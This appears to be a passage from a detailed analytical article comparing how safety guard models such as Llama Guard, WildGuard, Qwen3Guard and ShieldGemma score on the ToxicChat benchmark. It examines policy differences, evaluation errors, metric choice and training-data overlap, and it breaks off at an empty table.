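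Even the 1.7-point lead is not a like-for-like comparison. HaloGuard's training data drew on 5,082 prompts from ToxicChat's training half, which the developers used as models for realistic phrasing and as examples of conversational toxicity. They excluded the test half, so this is not cheating. But HaloGuard could still have learned how ToxicChat's users write, and perhaps how its annotators judged their prompts, so its score is a poor guide to its performance on an unfamiliar chatbot's traffic. The Qwen Team's description of Qwen3Guard's 1.19 million training examples does not name the public datasets among them, so it is unknown how much ToxicChat data, if any, Qwen3Guard was trained on.

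LR-Guard, introduced in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), reached a similar level, 83.7%, when trained on ToxicChat. Versions trained on two other datasets scored about 70%. Most of the paper's comparison figures also come from an earlier paper.

HaloGuard's developers suspected that many of the remaining errors came from wrong labels in the benchmarks. They reviewed 1,420 cases from their English tests in which the guard disagreed with the label, and judged the label wrong in 51.5% of them. The share was 77% among prompts labelled harmful that the guard had let through, and 3% among prompts labelled safe that it had flagged. One prompt labelled harmful was a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you", and another was a request for a joke about men. Correcting these labels raises the smaller model's average F1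 from 90.9% to 95.3%.

However, the reviewers applied HaloGuard's own policy, which covers requests for harmful help but not insults that ask for nothing. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, a prompt that only swears at the chatbot should score near zero, though it is toxic under a definition of offensive language like ToxicChat's. The review is therefore better evidence of how often the benchmarks' policies differ from HaloGuard's than of how often their annotators made mistakes.

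OpenGuardrails scored 79.1% on ToxicChat in English and 84.8% on a Chinese translation. Every other guard in the paper's tables did worse in Chinese, with losses ranging from 0.3 points for the smallest Qwen3Guard in strict mode to almost 25 points for NemoGuard. Wang and Li also released a collection of Chinese safety data that includes a translation of ToxicChat. Training the guard on any of that data could explain its higher Chinese score, but the paper does not make clear whether they did so.

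AprielGuard and YuFeng-XGuard have lower scores, but their developers ran all the guards in their comparisons themselves. Qwen3Guard's loose mode came first on ToxicChat in both comparisons, by 7 to 8 points, which is stronger evidence for Qwen3Guard than the Qwen Team's own table. YuFeng-XGuard's smaller model beat the larger one it was trained to imitate, 74.4% to 71.1%, so more parameters did not help on this benchmark. AprielGuard can write out its reasoning before the verdict, but this made little difference (72% with reasoning, 73% without).

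### Why later Llama Guards score below the first

In the WildGuard developers' test, the first Llama Guard scored 61.6% on ToxicChat and Llama Guard 2 scored 47.1%. Llama Guard 3 and 4 fell between the two, with 53.8% and 51.3% in the Qwen Team's table. Later reruns produced lower scores for both, such as 48.4% and 42.6% in *YuFeng-XGuard*. On other benchmarks, however, the newer versions do as well as the first or much better.

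| F1 (%) | ToxicChat | OpenAI's test set | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 61.6 | 75.8 | 93.0 | 67.2 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 47.1 | 76.1 | 95.8 | 94.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 53.8 | 79.5 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.3 | 73.5 | 98.0 | 97.2 |

The first two rows come from the WildGuard developers and the other two from the Qwen Team, which followed similar settings. Meta's guards became worse at matching ToxicChat's labels, but their gains on HarmBench rule out a general decline. They became far better at recognising requests for dangerous help.

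The two tasks differ in how they define harm. Inan and colleagues note that ToxicChat's annotators took their definition from a 2019 study of offensive tweets by Zampieri and colleagues. That definition covers insults, threats and profanity. Meta's model cards list 11 hazard categories for Llama Guard 2 and 14 for Llama Guard 3 and 4, based on a taxonomy from the industry consortium MLCommons. They include violent and non-violent crimes, child sexual exploitation, privacy, intellectual property, weapons of mass destruction, hate, self-harm and sexual content, and the later versions add defamation, elections and code interpreter abuse. None of the lists has a category for profanity or ordinary insults, and the hate category covers only attacks on people for characteristics such as race or religion.

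Other guards' scores fit this explanation. Qwen3Guard's policy explicitly includes offensive language, insults and harassment, ShieldGemma's includes harassment and obscenity, and WildGuard's training data includes toxic language. All three score at least 65% in the Qwen Team's table, well above Llama Guard 3 and 4. The table also covers RTP-LX, a multilingual set that *HaloGuard 1.0* describes as insults, hate speech and other offensive remarks that stand alone. On its English part, Llama Guard 3 scored 50.0% and Llama Guard 4 scored 37.6%, while WildGuard scored 93.9%.

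Llama Guard also erred in the expected direction, missing harmful content more often than it flagged harmless content. In *AprielGuard*'s safety tests, which pool ToxicChat with ten other datasets, Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 had a precision of 91% to 94% but a recall of only 67% to 71%. The paper doesn't report their precision and recall for ToxicChat alone.

Missing categories explain why the whole Llama Guard family does poorly on ToxicChat, but not why Llama Guard 2 scored 14.5 points lower than the first Llama Guard, whose six categories also left out profanity and ordinary insults. The base model changed from Llama 2 to Llama 3, but that probably explains little of the drop. When WildGuard's developers built their own guard on both models, the Llama 3 version scored only 2.7 points lower on ToxicChat.

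Meta's training data is a more likely cause. For Llama Guard 2, Meta started from the first Llama Guard's training set and focused on hard examples, adding altered versions of existing prompts with the opposite label. Training on such pairs teaches a guard where a category ends, so it may stop flagging prompts that are crude or unpleasant but violate none of its categories. The first Llama Guard may have flagged those prompts only because they resembled violations. This is an inference from how Meta made the data, and no published test isolates the effect.

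Jailbreak prompts account for some of the missed cases, but not most. The human-labelled test prompts include 91 labelled as jailbreaking, and all 91 must also be labelled toxic, since merging the two labels leaves the number of positives at 362. A guard that missed all 91 and made no other mistake would still have an F1 of 86%. Llama Guard has also improved on adversarial prompts, with recall in *AprielGuard*'s pooled tests rising from 23% for Llama Guard 2 to 37% for Llama Guard 3 and 48% for Llama Guard 4.

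A tester could check the explanation by adding a category for insults and profanity to Llama Guard 3's instructions and running the model on ToxicChat again. The improvement might be small, since in *Towards Safer Pretraining* adapting the policy to OpenAI's test set raised the same model's F1 on that set by only two points. If the gain on ToxicChat were similarly small, the cause would mainly be what Meta trained the model to flag, and editing the policy would not be enough to fix it.

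## Tests by outsiders who ran many guards under one procedure

Four teams have each run several guards on the same ToxicChat prompts. Bassani and Sanchez's *GuardBench* (2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the only one of the four comparisons that includes no guard made by its own team or a sponsor. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, produced *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards tested. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) and *HoloAegis* each compare their developers' own guard with its rivals.

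| Test | Own guard or sponsor in the comparison | ToxicChat prompts | Models with a ToxicChat result | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bassani and Sanchez, 2024 | neither | 5,083 | 12 | F1 |
| Artificial Analysis, 2026 | NVIDIA is a partner and made four of the models | 5,083 | 15 | F1, recall, specificity |
| Oblakov and colleagues, 2026 | own guard | 5,083 | 16 | F1 |
| *HoloAegis*, 2026 | own guard | 1,500 | 3 | ROC AUC |

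Testing every guard under one procedure removes many of the differences that make developers' tables hard to compare, but an error in that procedure can affect every guard's score. This seems to have happened in the HiveTraceGuard-Pro test, where Llama Guard 3 8B has an F1 of 30%, compared with about 53% elsewhere.

### GuardBench and the wording of a policy

Bassani and Sanchez tested open models on 40 safety datasets, including ToxicChat's full test set. They scored each model on its ordinary verdicts and reported F1 rather than AUPRC because, in their experience, AUPRC overemphasised precision and hid differences in recall.

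| Model | F1 on the full test half (%) | F1 on the human-labelled part, *WildGuard*'s test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat-T5-Large (trained on ToxicChat) | 82.2 | – |
| MD-Judge (trained on ToxicChat) | 81.6 | – |
| Aegis Permissive | 67.8 | 73.0 |
| Mistral 7B with MD-Judge's policy | 67.1 | – |
| Aegis Defensive | 57.7 | 70.0 |
| Llama Guard | 56.1 | 61.6 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 42.2 | 47.1 |
| Mistral 7B with its developers' moderation prompt | 41.5 | – |
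| Five content-moderation classifiers | 26.5 to 33.9 | – |

The two Mistral rows are the most informative because they compare two prompts on the same weights. Mistral 7B is a general-purpose model that was not trained as a guard. Replacing the moderation prompt with the policy from MD-Judge, a guard built on Mistral, raised its F1 by 25.6 points. According to Bassani and Sanchez, the two policies cover much of the same ground but differ in wording and structure. With MD-Judge's policy, Mistral 7B came within a point of Aegis Permissive and beat the original Llama Guard by 11 points. MD-Judge still scored 14.5 points higher than Mistral 7B, but it had been trained on ToxicChat's training half.

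The results also partly support the earlier inference that NVIDIA's scores for Aegis were lower than the WildGuard team's because NVIDIA included the prompts that Perspective had labelled. Bassani and Sanchez included those prompts too, and their ToxicChat scores are 5 to 12 points lower than the WildGuard team's for the four guards that both tested. On OpenAI's moderation test set, where both teams used all 1,680 prompts, their scores for the same guards differ by less than two points. So including the Perspective-labelled prompts does lower scores, most of all for Aegis Defensive, which flags the most. Bassani and Sanchez's 67.8% for Aegis Permissive is also very close to NVIDIA's 68%, but their 57.7% for Aegis Defensive is well below NVIDIA's 64%, so the prompts don't explain all the differences between teams.

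One of the five content-moderation classifiers is a HateBERT model further trained on implicit hate speech. It scored 33.9%, while plain HateBERT scored 11.6% in the 2023 table. The extra training may explain some of the difference, but the result is consistent with the suspicion that something went wrong in the original HateBERT test.

Bassani and Sanchez did not test Perspective or OpenAI's endpoint. Their later *GuardBench Leaderboard* covers newer guards but pools more than 30,000 English prompts from many datasets, so it can't show how a guard does on ToxicChat alone.

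### The Artificial Analysis test and its policies

Artificial Analysis tested fifteen models, some in several modes, and says it conducted the analysis independently. Four of the models are NVIDIA's. The model card for one of these, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), is dated 2 June, so the test probably took place around then or later. The test also covers two OpenAI products that earlier comparisons lacked: the current moderation endpoint (omni-moderation) and gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that reads a written policy and reasons about whether a message violates it.

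Artificial Analysis had each model classify 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuard's test set and 450 from XSTest, which tests whether guards wrongly flag harmless prompts that contain alarming words. It ran the models at temperature 0, so that they always chose the most probable next token, and left any slot for a chatbot's reply empty. It published the text of every prompt it used. Its main score is the average F1 across the three datasets, weighted equally. The scores are in interactive charts, and the article's text gives no figure for ToxicChat.

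Artificial Analysis weighted the test sets equally so that ToxicChat, by far the largest, would not dominate. ToxicChat can still influence the ranking most because toxic prompts are so rare in it.

| Recall and specificity | F1 on ToxicChat (362 toxic, 4,721 non-toxic) | F1 on XSTest (200 unsafe, 250 safe) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 95% | 65% | 86% |
| 80% and 98% | 78% | 88% |

Raising specificity by three points raises F1 by about 12 points on ToxicChat and 2 on XSTest. A guard that rarely raises false alarms can therefore improve its average considerably through ToxicChat alone. This makes the separate charts for recall and specificity more useful than the average, because neither rate depends directly on how common harmful examples are in a dataset.

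The policies are harder to standardize. Artificial Analysis ran most guards with the instructions their developers document, but three product lines expect the user to supply a policy. For each of those, it wrote one policy and used it unchanged on all three datasets. The table compares these policies with the one NVIDIA documents for its Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard.

| Guard | Author of the policy | Adult sexual content | Insults and profanity | Jailbreak attempts |
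|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | NVIDIA | listed as "Sexual" | harassment and profanity listed | not listed |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B and 120B | Artificial Analysis | consensual romance is safe | harassment listed, profanity not | not listed |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Artificial Analysis | not listed | harassment listed, profanity not | not listed |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 8B (IBM) | Artificial Analysis | only sexual exploitation listed | harassment listed, profanity not | listed |

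Artificial Analysis gave ShieldGemma a single rule, headed "No Dangerous Content", whereas Google's own test had also covered sexually explicit content and obscenity. Artificial Analysis notes that its rule covers more than the four categories ShieldGemma advertises. The rule does add fraud, privacy abuse and cyber abuse, but it omits one of the four, sexually explicit content. It also permits benign fiction, which could exempt some of the erotic stories that users asked Vicuna to write. A low recall for ShieldGemma on ToxicChat in this test would therefore be partly a result of the rule it was given.

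The gpt-oss-safeguard policy goes further and lists "Write a steamy romance scene between two consenting adults" as an example of a safe request. The only sexual content it prohibits is material that involves minors or is non-consensual or exploitative. That rule is sensible for many products, but wherever ToxicChat's annotators labelled such a request toxic, gpt-oss-safeguard is marked wrong for following its policy correctly. The same happens with messages that only swear at the chatbot, because the policy doesn't mention profanity. ToxicChat's single label doesn't show how many prompts this affects.

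NVIDIA's policy covers nearly everything that a definition of offensive language would include, which gave its guards an advantage in recall unrelated to the partnership. The advantage may not carry over to F1, because the policy also lists copyright, unauthorised advice, "Needs Caution" and "Immoral/Unethical", and on ToxicChat a broad policy can lose more through false alarms than it gains in recall. The Mistral result from GuardBench suggests that much could depend on the wording. An outside test with one policy per guard only measures how each guard performs under that policy, and a different wording could change the score by more than the gap between two guards ranked next to each other.

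Two of the other scores depend on how Artificial Analysis converted answers into a binary verdict, and its methodology describes that step only in general terms. Qwen3Guard can label a prompt "controversial", and counting those prompts as unsafe lowers the 8B model's score by about 14 points in its developers' own test. For omni-moderation, the natural choice is the endpoint's true-or-false flag. The previous endpoint's flag scored far below what its category scores could achieve at a lower threshold, so a result from the flag alone would be weak evidence of how well the new model ranks prompts.

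### Why Llama Guard scores only 30% in the HiveTraceGuard-Pro test

Oblakov and colleagues ran HiveTraceGuard-Pro, their small guard for Russian and English, and 34 other guards on 19 groups of benchmarks. They used an adapter for each guard that kept its documented prompt format. On ToxicChat, their guard scored below eight of the 14 other guards in the main comparison, so there is no sign that they tilted this benchmark in its favour. All the ToxicChat scores are oddly low.

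| Guard | F1, Oblakov and colleagues (%) | F1 published earlier (%) | Recall, worked out (%) | Non-toxic prompts flagged, worked out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | 61 | – | 59 | 3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 58 | 68.9 (strict) | 54 | 3 |
| OpenGuardrails | 56 | 79.1 | 44 | 1 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 55 | 71.1 | 49 | 2 |
| SingGuard 2B | 54 | – | 52 | 3 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 53 | 74.4 | 45 | 2 |
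| HiveTraceGuard-Pro 0.6B | 51 | – | 42 | 2 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | 51 | – | – | – |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety 4B | 49 | – | – | – |
| WildGuard 7B | 44 | 70.8 | – | – |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 30 | 53.8 | – | – |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 26 | 51.3 | – | – |

The test used the full half, so some drop is normal, but that cannot explain a fall to 30%. Liu and colleagues measured an F1 of 53.1% for Llama Guard 3 on the 2,853 human-labelled prompts. Even if it raised no false alarms on those prompts, it would have to flag at least 380 (17%) of the 2,230 prompts that Perspective had rated least toxic for its F1 to fall to 30%. In the same study, it flagged only 2% of ordinary harmless requests in Russian.

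Oblakov and colleagues warn that an unexpectedly low score may reflect the adapter or the benchmark, but their adapters worked on OpenAI's moderation test set. Llama Guard 3 scored 79.0% there in this study and 79.5% in the table that *OpenGuardrails* reprints, and WildGuard scored 72.7% and 72.1%. The smallest Qwen3Guard scored 66.1%, close to its published strict-mode score of 66.5% and far from its loose-mode score of 77.6%, so the team evidently counted "controversial" as unsafe. Missing answers can't explain a low score either, because the team left out prompts for which a guard gave no usable verdict, and this can raise a score but never lower it.

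The appendix contains enough to find out which kind of error the guards made. For seven guards it gives a second ToxicChat score, the harmonic mean of recall r and specificity s. Together with F1, this gives two equations in two unknowns:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2rs}{r+s}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot 362\,r}{362\,r + 4721\,(1-s) + 362}$$

These assume the usual 362 toxic prompts. Solving them for HiveTraceGuard-Pro gives a recall of 42.0%, which matches the 58.0% miss rate the paper reports, so the assumption seems sound. The last two columns of the table show the solutions for all seven guards.

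All seven raised few false alarms and missed at least 41% of the toxic prompts. These miss rates conflict with other tests. *AprielGuard* reports an F1 of 81% for Qwen3Guard 8B in loose mode on nearly the same prompts, which requires a recall of at least 68%. Strict mode flags everything that loose mode flags and more, so its recall must also be at least 68%, but this test measured 54%. Using the full half or only the human-labelled part doesn't change recall, because both contain the same toxic prompts.

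A shared factor therefore appears to have lowered every guard's recall on ToxicChat. The guards may have judged Vicuna's replies, which are also in the dataset, while the labels described the users' prompts. A reply that refuses a toxic request is harmless, so guards tested this way would miss many "toxic" cases and raise few false alarms, as these guards did. The paper does not confirm this explanation, and the team has not released its evaluation code. Whatever the cause, 30% and 26% are poor estimates of how well Llama Guard 3 and 4 detect toxic prompts, and a developer who used them as baselines would make a new guard look far better than it is.

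### HoloAegis and the area under the ROC curve

HoloAegis needs no fine-tuned language model. An off-the-shelf text encoder turns each prompt into a point on a high-dimensional sphere. The developers condense labelled safe and unsafe prompts beforehand into 300 reference points of each kind. A new prompt's score depends on how close it is to the ten nearest points in each group. The first version of *HoloAegis* gave figures for language-model guards that were averages taken from different papers. The September 2026 revision withdrew those figures and replaced them with new runs on identical prompts.

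| Guard | ROC AUC on 1,500 ToxicChat prompts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 0.963 | 0.952 to 0.974 |
| HoloAegis | 0.962 | 0.944 to 0.977 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.862 | 0.826 to 0.893 |

The tie between HoloAegis and WildGuard is less surprising because HoloAegis's reference points came from ToxicChat's own training half. The revision also stopped calling the method "zero-shot" for that reason. The two guards seem to make different mistakes, since sending the prompts on which HoloAegis was unsure to WildGuard scored 0.975, higher than either guard alone. The comparison between WildGuard and ShieldGemma is fairer, although the paper doesn't specify whether ShieldGemma was run with a question for each harm type, as in Google's test. WildGuard ranked a random toxic prompt below a random non-toxic one about 4% of the time, compared with about 14% for ShieldGemma 2B.

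A ROC AUC of 0.96 is not directly comparable with AUPRCs of 0.70 for Llama Guard or 0.81 for the largest ShieldGemma, because the two measures treat false alarms differently. A ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate, the share of non-toxic prompts that the guard flags. ToxicChat's test half has 4,721 non-toxic prompts, so 100 false alarms raise that rate by only about 2 percentage points. A precision-recall curve compares false alarms with correct flags, of which there can be at most 362, so the same 100 false alarms have a much larger effect. Random guessing gives a ROC AUC of 0.5 at any prevalence, but an AUPRC of only about 0.07 on the full test half.

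If one of 100 prompts is toxic and a guard gives it the fifth-highest toxicity score, that prompt ranks above 95 of the 99 harmless ones, so the ROC AUC is 0.96. A threshold just low enough to catch the toxic prompt also flags four harmless ones, so precision there is one in five and the AUPRC is 0.20.

The HoloAegis paper includes a figure that shows the same effect on real data. On the full test half, in a run with a ROC AUC of 0.955, the guard had to flag 10.8% of the non-toxic prompts to catch 90% of the toxic ones. With a prevalence π of 7.1%, its precision at that threshold is:

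$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}} = \frac{0.071 \times 0.9}{0.071 \times 0.9 + 0.929 \times 0.108} \approx 0.39$$

Here R is recall and FPR is the false positive rate. The guard would correctly flag about 326 toxic prompts and wrongly flag about 510 harmless ones, for an F1 of 54%. A ROC AUC also can't be converted into an AUPRC, because it doesn't show whether the misplaced harmless prompts are at the top of the list, where they lower precision most, or further down.

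### Where the rankings agree and where they reverse

The best-supported finding is that the later Llama Guards do poorly on ToxicChat. Bassani and Sanchez scored Llama Guard 2 almost 14 points below the first Llama Guard. In the main comparison by Oblakov and colleagues, three versions of Llama Guard 3 and 4 took the last three of fifteen places, though doubts about that comparison's ToxicChat scores make this weaker evidence. Aegis Permissive also consistently beat the first Llama Guard, by 10 to 12 points of F1 in NVIDIA's test, the WildGuard team's test and GuardBench.

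WildGuard's position is much less certain. It is two points ahead of Qwen3Guard 8B in strict mode in the Qwen Team's table, but 14 points behind in the HiveTraceGuard-Pro test. Two results from developers also reversed in that test. OpenGuardrails fell from ten points above strict Qwen3Guard to two points below, and the larger YuFeng-XGuard moved ahead of the smaller one. If the guards in that test judged the wrong text, these reversals are not evidence about prompt moderation. For the same reason, the test is only weak evidence that NVIDIA's two guards, at 51% and 49%, trail Qwen3Guard on ToxicChat, though NVIDIA had no part in the comparison.

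The *Benchmarks & Model Cards* page from Mozilla.ai, which maintains a software library for running guards, allows two scores in the same ranking only if they share the dataset release, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and test software. It gives scores from the November 2023 and January 2024 releases of ToxicChat as an example of scores to keep apart. Under that rule, each of the four tests would need a separate table.

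Yibo Hu's *Safety-Flag* (2026) compares four guards on identical items from seven benchmarks. One of these is "ToxiChat", spelled with one c, a 2021 set of dialogues derived from Reddit, so its figures are not ToxicChat scores. On average in *Safety-Flag*, ShieldGemma 9B missed 50% of harmful items and flagged 4% of harmless ones, while WildGuard missed 11% and flagged 13%. *IntentionReasoner* found the same pattern of errors on ToxicChat.

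## Training experiments: how much comes from data that resembles the test

In most published experiments, training a model on ToxicChat's training half instead of on other data raises its F1 on the test half by about 9 to 20 points. HaloGuard 1.0, whose training data drew on the training half, leads Aegis Permissive, the best guard in the 2024 *WildGuard* comparison, by 11.5 points. The difference in training data could explain all of that lead.

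### A small model trained on ToxicChat

Lin and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 2023 with RoBERTa-base, a general-purpose text encoder with about 125 million parameters. They trained it separately on each of six older datasets, on all six combined, and on ToxicChat's training half. They cut the older datasets to a manageable size and repeated every run with five random seeds.

| Training data | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%), with standard deviation | Jailbreaking recall (%) |
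|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat's training half | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 (1.2) | 83.5 |
| ConvAbuse (conversations with three older chatbots) | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 (8.0) | 32.3 |
| RealToxicityPrompts (sentences from web pages) | 36.9 | 67.5 | 47.7 (1.4) | 37.7 |
| All six older datasets | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 (0.9) | 5.1 |
| ToxiGen (text written by GPT-3) | 20.4 | 61.3 | 30.5 (1.8) | 80.0 |
| Jigsaw (online comments) | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 (4.3) | 4.7 |
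| HSTA (tweets) | 22.6 | 15.9 | 18.6 (2.5) | 7.9 |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 |

Training on all six older datasets together gave a worse result than training on either of the best two alone, so a lack of data was not the main problem. ConvAbuse, the only older set drawn from conversations with chatbots, did best, but its F1 varied so much between runs that its lead over RealToxicityPrompts is uncertain.

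Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to a difference in domain, since people write differently to a chatbot than on social media. But a model trained on ToxicChat also learns what the dataset's four annotators considered toxic and how rare toxic prompts are, and the experiment does not separate these effects from domain. The ToxiGen model flagged about 1,100 test prompts, three times the number that were toxic, so a higher threshold might have improved its score without new training data.

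RoBERTa's 72.1% is slightly higher than WildGuard's 70.8% and well above the first Llama Guard's 61.6%, although those guards have more than 50 times as many parameters. The comparison is unequal because RoBERTa was trained on about 5,000 prompts from the same demo, the same two weeks and the same annotators as the test, while the two guards learned what counts as harmful from other data. RoBERTa's score is a good estimate of how well a small model can do when trained on 5,000 labelled prompts from the traffic it will screen, but it is a poor guide to how that model would do on another chatbot's traffic.

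Lin and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on Vicuna's replies instead of the users' prompts, and its F1 fell to 63.3%. Using both raised F1 to 72.6%, but the gain over prompts alone was within the variation between runs. Replies evidently contain a good deal of information about the prompt, but a model can use it only if it has learned, for example, that a refusal often follows a toxic prompt.

### The same guard with three training sets

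A research group at the University of Arizona has repeated the experiment with newer models and with datasets made for training guards. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) trained small encoders separately on the data from *Aegis2.0*, WildGuard's data and ToxicChat's training half. They compared plain encoders with their own design, LEG, which also marks the words that make a prompt unsafe. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) did the same with ARBITER, an 8-billion-parameter guard that generates arguments for a safe and an unsafe reading of each prompt before classifying it. LR-Guard, the group's faster successor to ARBITER, classifies prompts without writing out those arguments.

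| F1 on ToxicChat (%) | Trained on *Aegis2.0* data | Trained on WildGuard data | Trained on ToxicChat | Gain over the better alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain encoder, 86M | 57.1 | 57.9 | 76.6 | 18.7 |
| Plain encoder, 304M | 61.2 | 59.3 | 74.5 | 13.3 |
| LEG, 86M | 67.6 | 55.3 | 68.7 | 1.1 |
| LEG, 304M | 70.0 | 61.7 | 78.6 | 8.6 |
| ARBITER, 8B | 71.8 | 68.0 | 82.3 | 10.5 |
| LR-Guard, 8B | 70.4 | 69.3 | 83.7 | 13.3 |

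The smaller LEG model is the exception, gaining almost nothing from ToxicChat's data. It scored eight points below the plain encoder of the same size trained on the same prompts. Its extra training on explanations may have lowered its score, since ToxicChat has few toxic prompts for learning which words matter.

ARBITER's F1 is 10 to 15 points higher than the plain 86M encoder's when the models are trained on data other than ToxicChat, but only 6 points higher when they are trained on ToxicChat itself. A large language model therefore seems to help most when the test data differs from the training data. The two models also differ in training method, so size may not explain the whole gap.

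*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* compares three versions of ARBITER, each trained on a different dataset. The version trained on ToxicChat did worst on both other test sets. It scored 78.9% on the *Aegis2.0* test and 73.4% on WildGuard's, where the versions trained on matching data scored 87.2% and 89.1%. Each version did best on the test that matched its training data, but the lead was about twice as large on ToxicChat (10.5 points over the next-best version, against about 5 on each of the others).

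### How much ToxicChat data Llama Guard needed

Inan and colleagues tested whether a model already trained as a guard needs less data resembling the test. They fine-tuned Llama Guard and its base model, Llama 2 7B, on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of ToxicChat's training data. Llama Guard did better than Llama 2 when both were trained on the same amount of data, and with 20% of the data it reached about the same AUPRC as Llama 2 did with all of it.

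Twenty per cent of the training half is about 1,000 prompts, roughly 70 of them toxic. Meta's earlier safety training, on about 10,500 examples labelled under a different policy, thus replaced some 4,000 ToxicChat prompts. This is probably the most useful result in the Llama Guard paper for a company with its own chatbot, because labelling 1,000 messages takes a few days.

Part of Llama Guard's head start may come from having already learned the output format, rather than from recognising harm better. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 produced only malformed answers instead of "safe" or "unsafe", so Inan and colleagues set its AUPRC to zero. It had to learn both the format and what counts as toxic from the same examples. Models can usually learn a two-word format quickly, so this should matter most with 10% of the training data and little with 100%. The 10% sample also contains only about 36 toxic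 prompts, so a different draw could have given a noticeably different result.

Meta released Llama Guard without this extra training, so its published ToxicChat scores are zero-shot (achieved without any examples from the benchmark).

### WildGuard without its real-user prompts

WildGuard's training data did not include ToxicChat either, but it did include 1,888 prompts that real users had sent to other chatbots. The developers retrained the model several times, leaving out one source of data each time.

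| Source left out | F1 on ToxicChat (%) | F1 on OpenAI's test set (%) | F1 on the first Aegis test set (%) | F1 on HarmBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 72.1 | 89.4 | 98.9 |
| Real users' prompts | 60.5 | 69.8 | 90.2 | 100.0 |
| Synthetic direct requests | 75.3 | 73.5 | 90.6 | 79.3 |
| Synthetic jailbreak-style prompts | 71.1 | 75.3 | 90.9 | 86.7 |
| Annotators' prompts | 71.5 | 71.1 | 79.4 | 99.4 |

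Without the real users' prompts, WildGuard lost 10.3 points on ToxicChat and at most 2.3 on the other tests shown. Leaving out any other source improved its ToxicChat score. Its Aegis score fell by a similar amount, 10 points, without the annotators' prompts. *WildGuard* reports that this source includes the 3,099 prompts in the Aegis training set, which probably explains the drop. In both cases, the guard did much better on a benchmark after training on a small amount of closely related data.

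The real users' prompts came from two public collections, WildChat and *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), the second compiled by LMSYS, which also hosted the Vicuna demo. These prompts show how people really write to chatbots, so the gain could come from a similarity that would help WildGuard on any chatbot's traffic. It could also come from duplicates, if some of the training prompts are in ToxicChat's test half too, and these would help only on the test. The same person's message might be in both the training data and ToxicChat, or different people might have pasted in the same jailbreak from a web forum.

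Rough arithmetic suggests that duplicates alone are unlikely to explain WildGuard's drop in F1 from 70.8% to 60.5%. *IntentionReasoner* measured a 9.1% miss rate, which means WildGuard catches about 329 of the 362 toxic test prompts. For its F1 to fall that far, it would have to miss about 70 more toxic prompts, raise about 160 more false alarms, or do some of both. If duplicates explained all 70 or so extra misses, nearly a fifth of the toxic test prompts would need a close copy among the 944 training prompts labelled harmful. If they explained the extra false alarms, about 160 harmless test prompts would need copies among 944 harmless training prompts drawn from very large collections.

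Copied jailbreaks are the most likely explanation for so many matches, because one popular template could match dozens of the 91 jailbreaking prompts in the test half. However, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which labelled these training prompts, caught only about 9 of 86 jailbreaking prompts in the 2023 test. It would therefore have labelled many copied jailbreaks "harmless", which would lower WildGuard's score on ToxicChat. OpenAI had updated the endpoint by 2024, so this argument is only suggestive.

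A direct check would start by counting the test prompts that have copies in the training data. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, describes a suitable method, which splits prompts into tokens and finds runs of eight tokens that a test prompt shares with a training prompt. A test prompt overlaps with a training prompt if more than half of its tokens are in runs the two share. Prompts shorter than eight tokens need a separate search for exact matches.

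The tester would then remove the overlapping prompts from WildGuard's training data, retrain it, and compare it with the original and with the version trained without real users' prompts. A ToxicChat score still near 71% would mean the gain came from similar prompts, a score near 60% would mean it came from duplicates, and a score in between would mean both contributed. Another version could take its real prompts only from WildChat, which would remove the connection with LMSYS. WildGuard's developers report that one training run takes about five hours on four GPUs, so the check would need little compute. They do not appear to have published an overlap count for ToxicChat.

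### Measured overlap and declared training data

After training HiveTraceGuard-Pro, Oblakov and colleagues searched its 464,092 training examples for text from each benchmark and found at least 3.2% of ToxicChat, or about 325 prompts. They searched for all 10,166 ToxicChat prompts, not just the test half, so the share of test prompts affected could be higher or lower. Their search could not find translated or deliberately garbled copies, and about 60% of the training data is in Russian, including a translation of WildGuard's data.

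Removing the overlapping prompts from the test changed the guard's F1 on ToxicChat by no more than 1.7 points. On the *Aegis2.0* prompts, where the overlap was 21.3%, the strictest removal rule lowered F1 only from 82.3% to 80.9%. This kind of overlap seems to raise scores less than one might fear. But the guard had still trained on the overlapping prompts when it judged the remaining ones, so only retraining it without them would show what it would have scored.

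Duplicates are probably not the main reason for the gains from ToxicChat's own training half either. Islam and Surdeanu compared the wording of their training and test sets and found low similarity between every pair, including ToxicChat's two halves. A few jailbreak templates could still appear in both halves, but they would have little effect on most of the 362 toxic prompts.

Developers differ in how much of this they disclose.

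| Guard | Known connection between its training data and ToxicChat |
|---|---|
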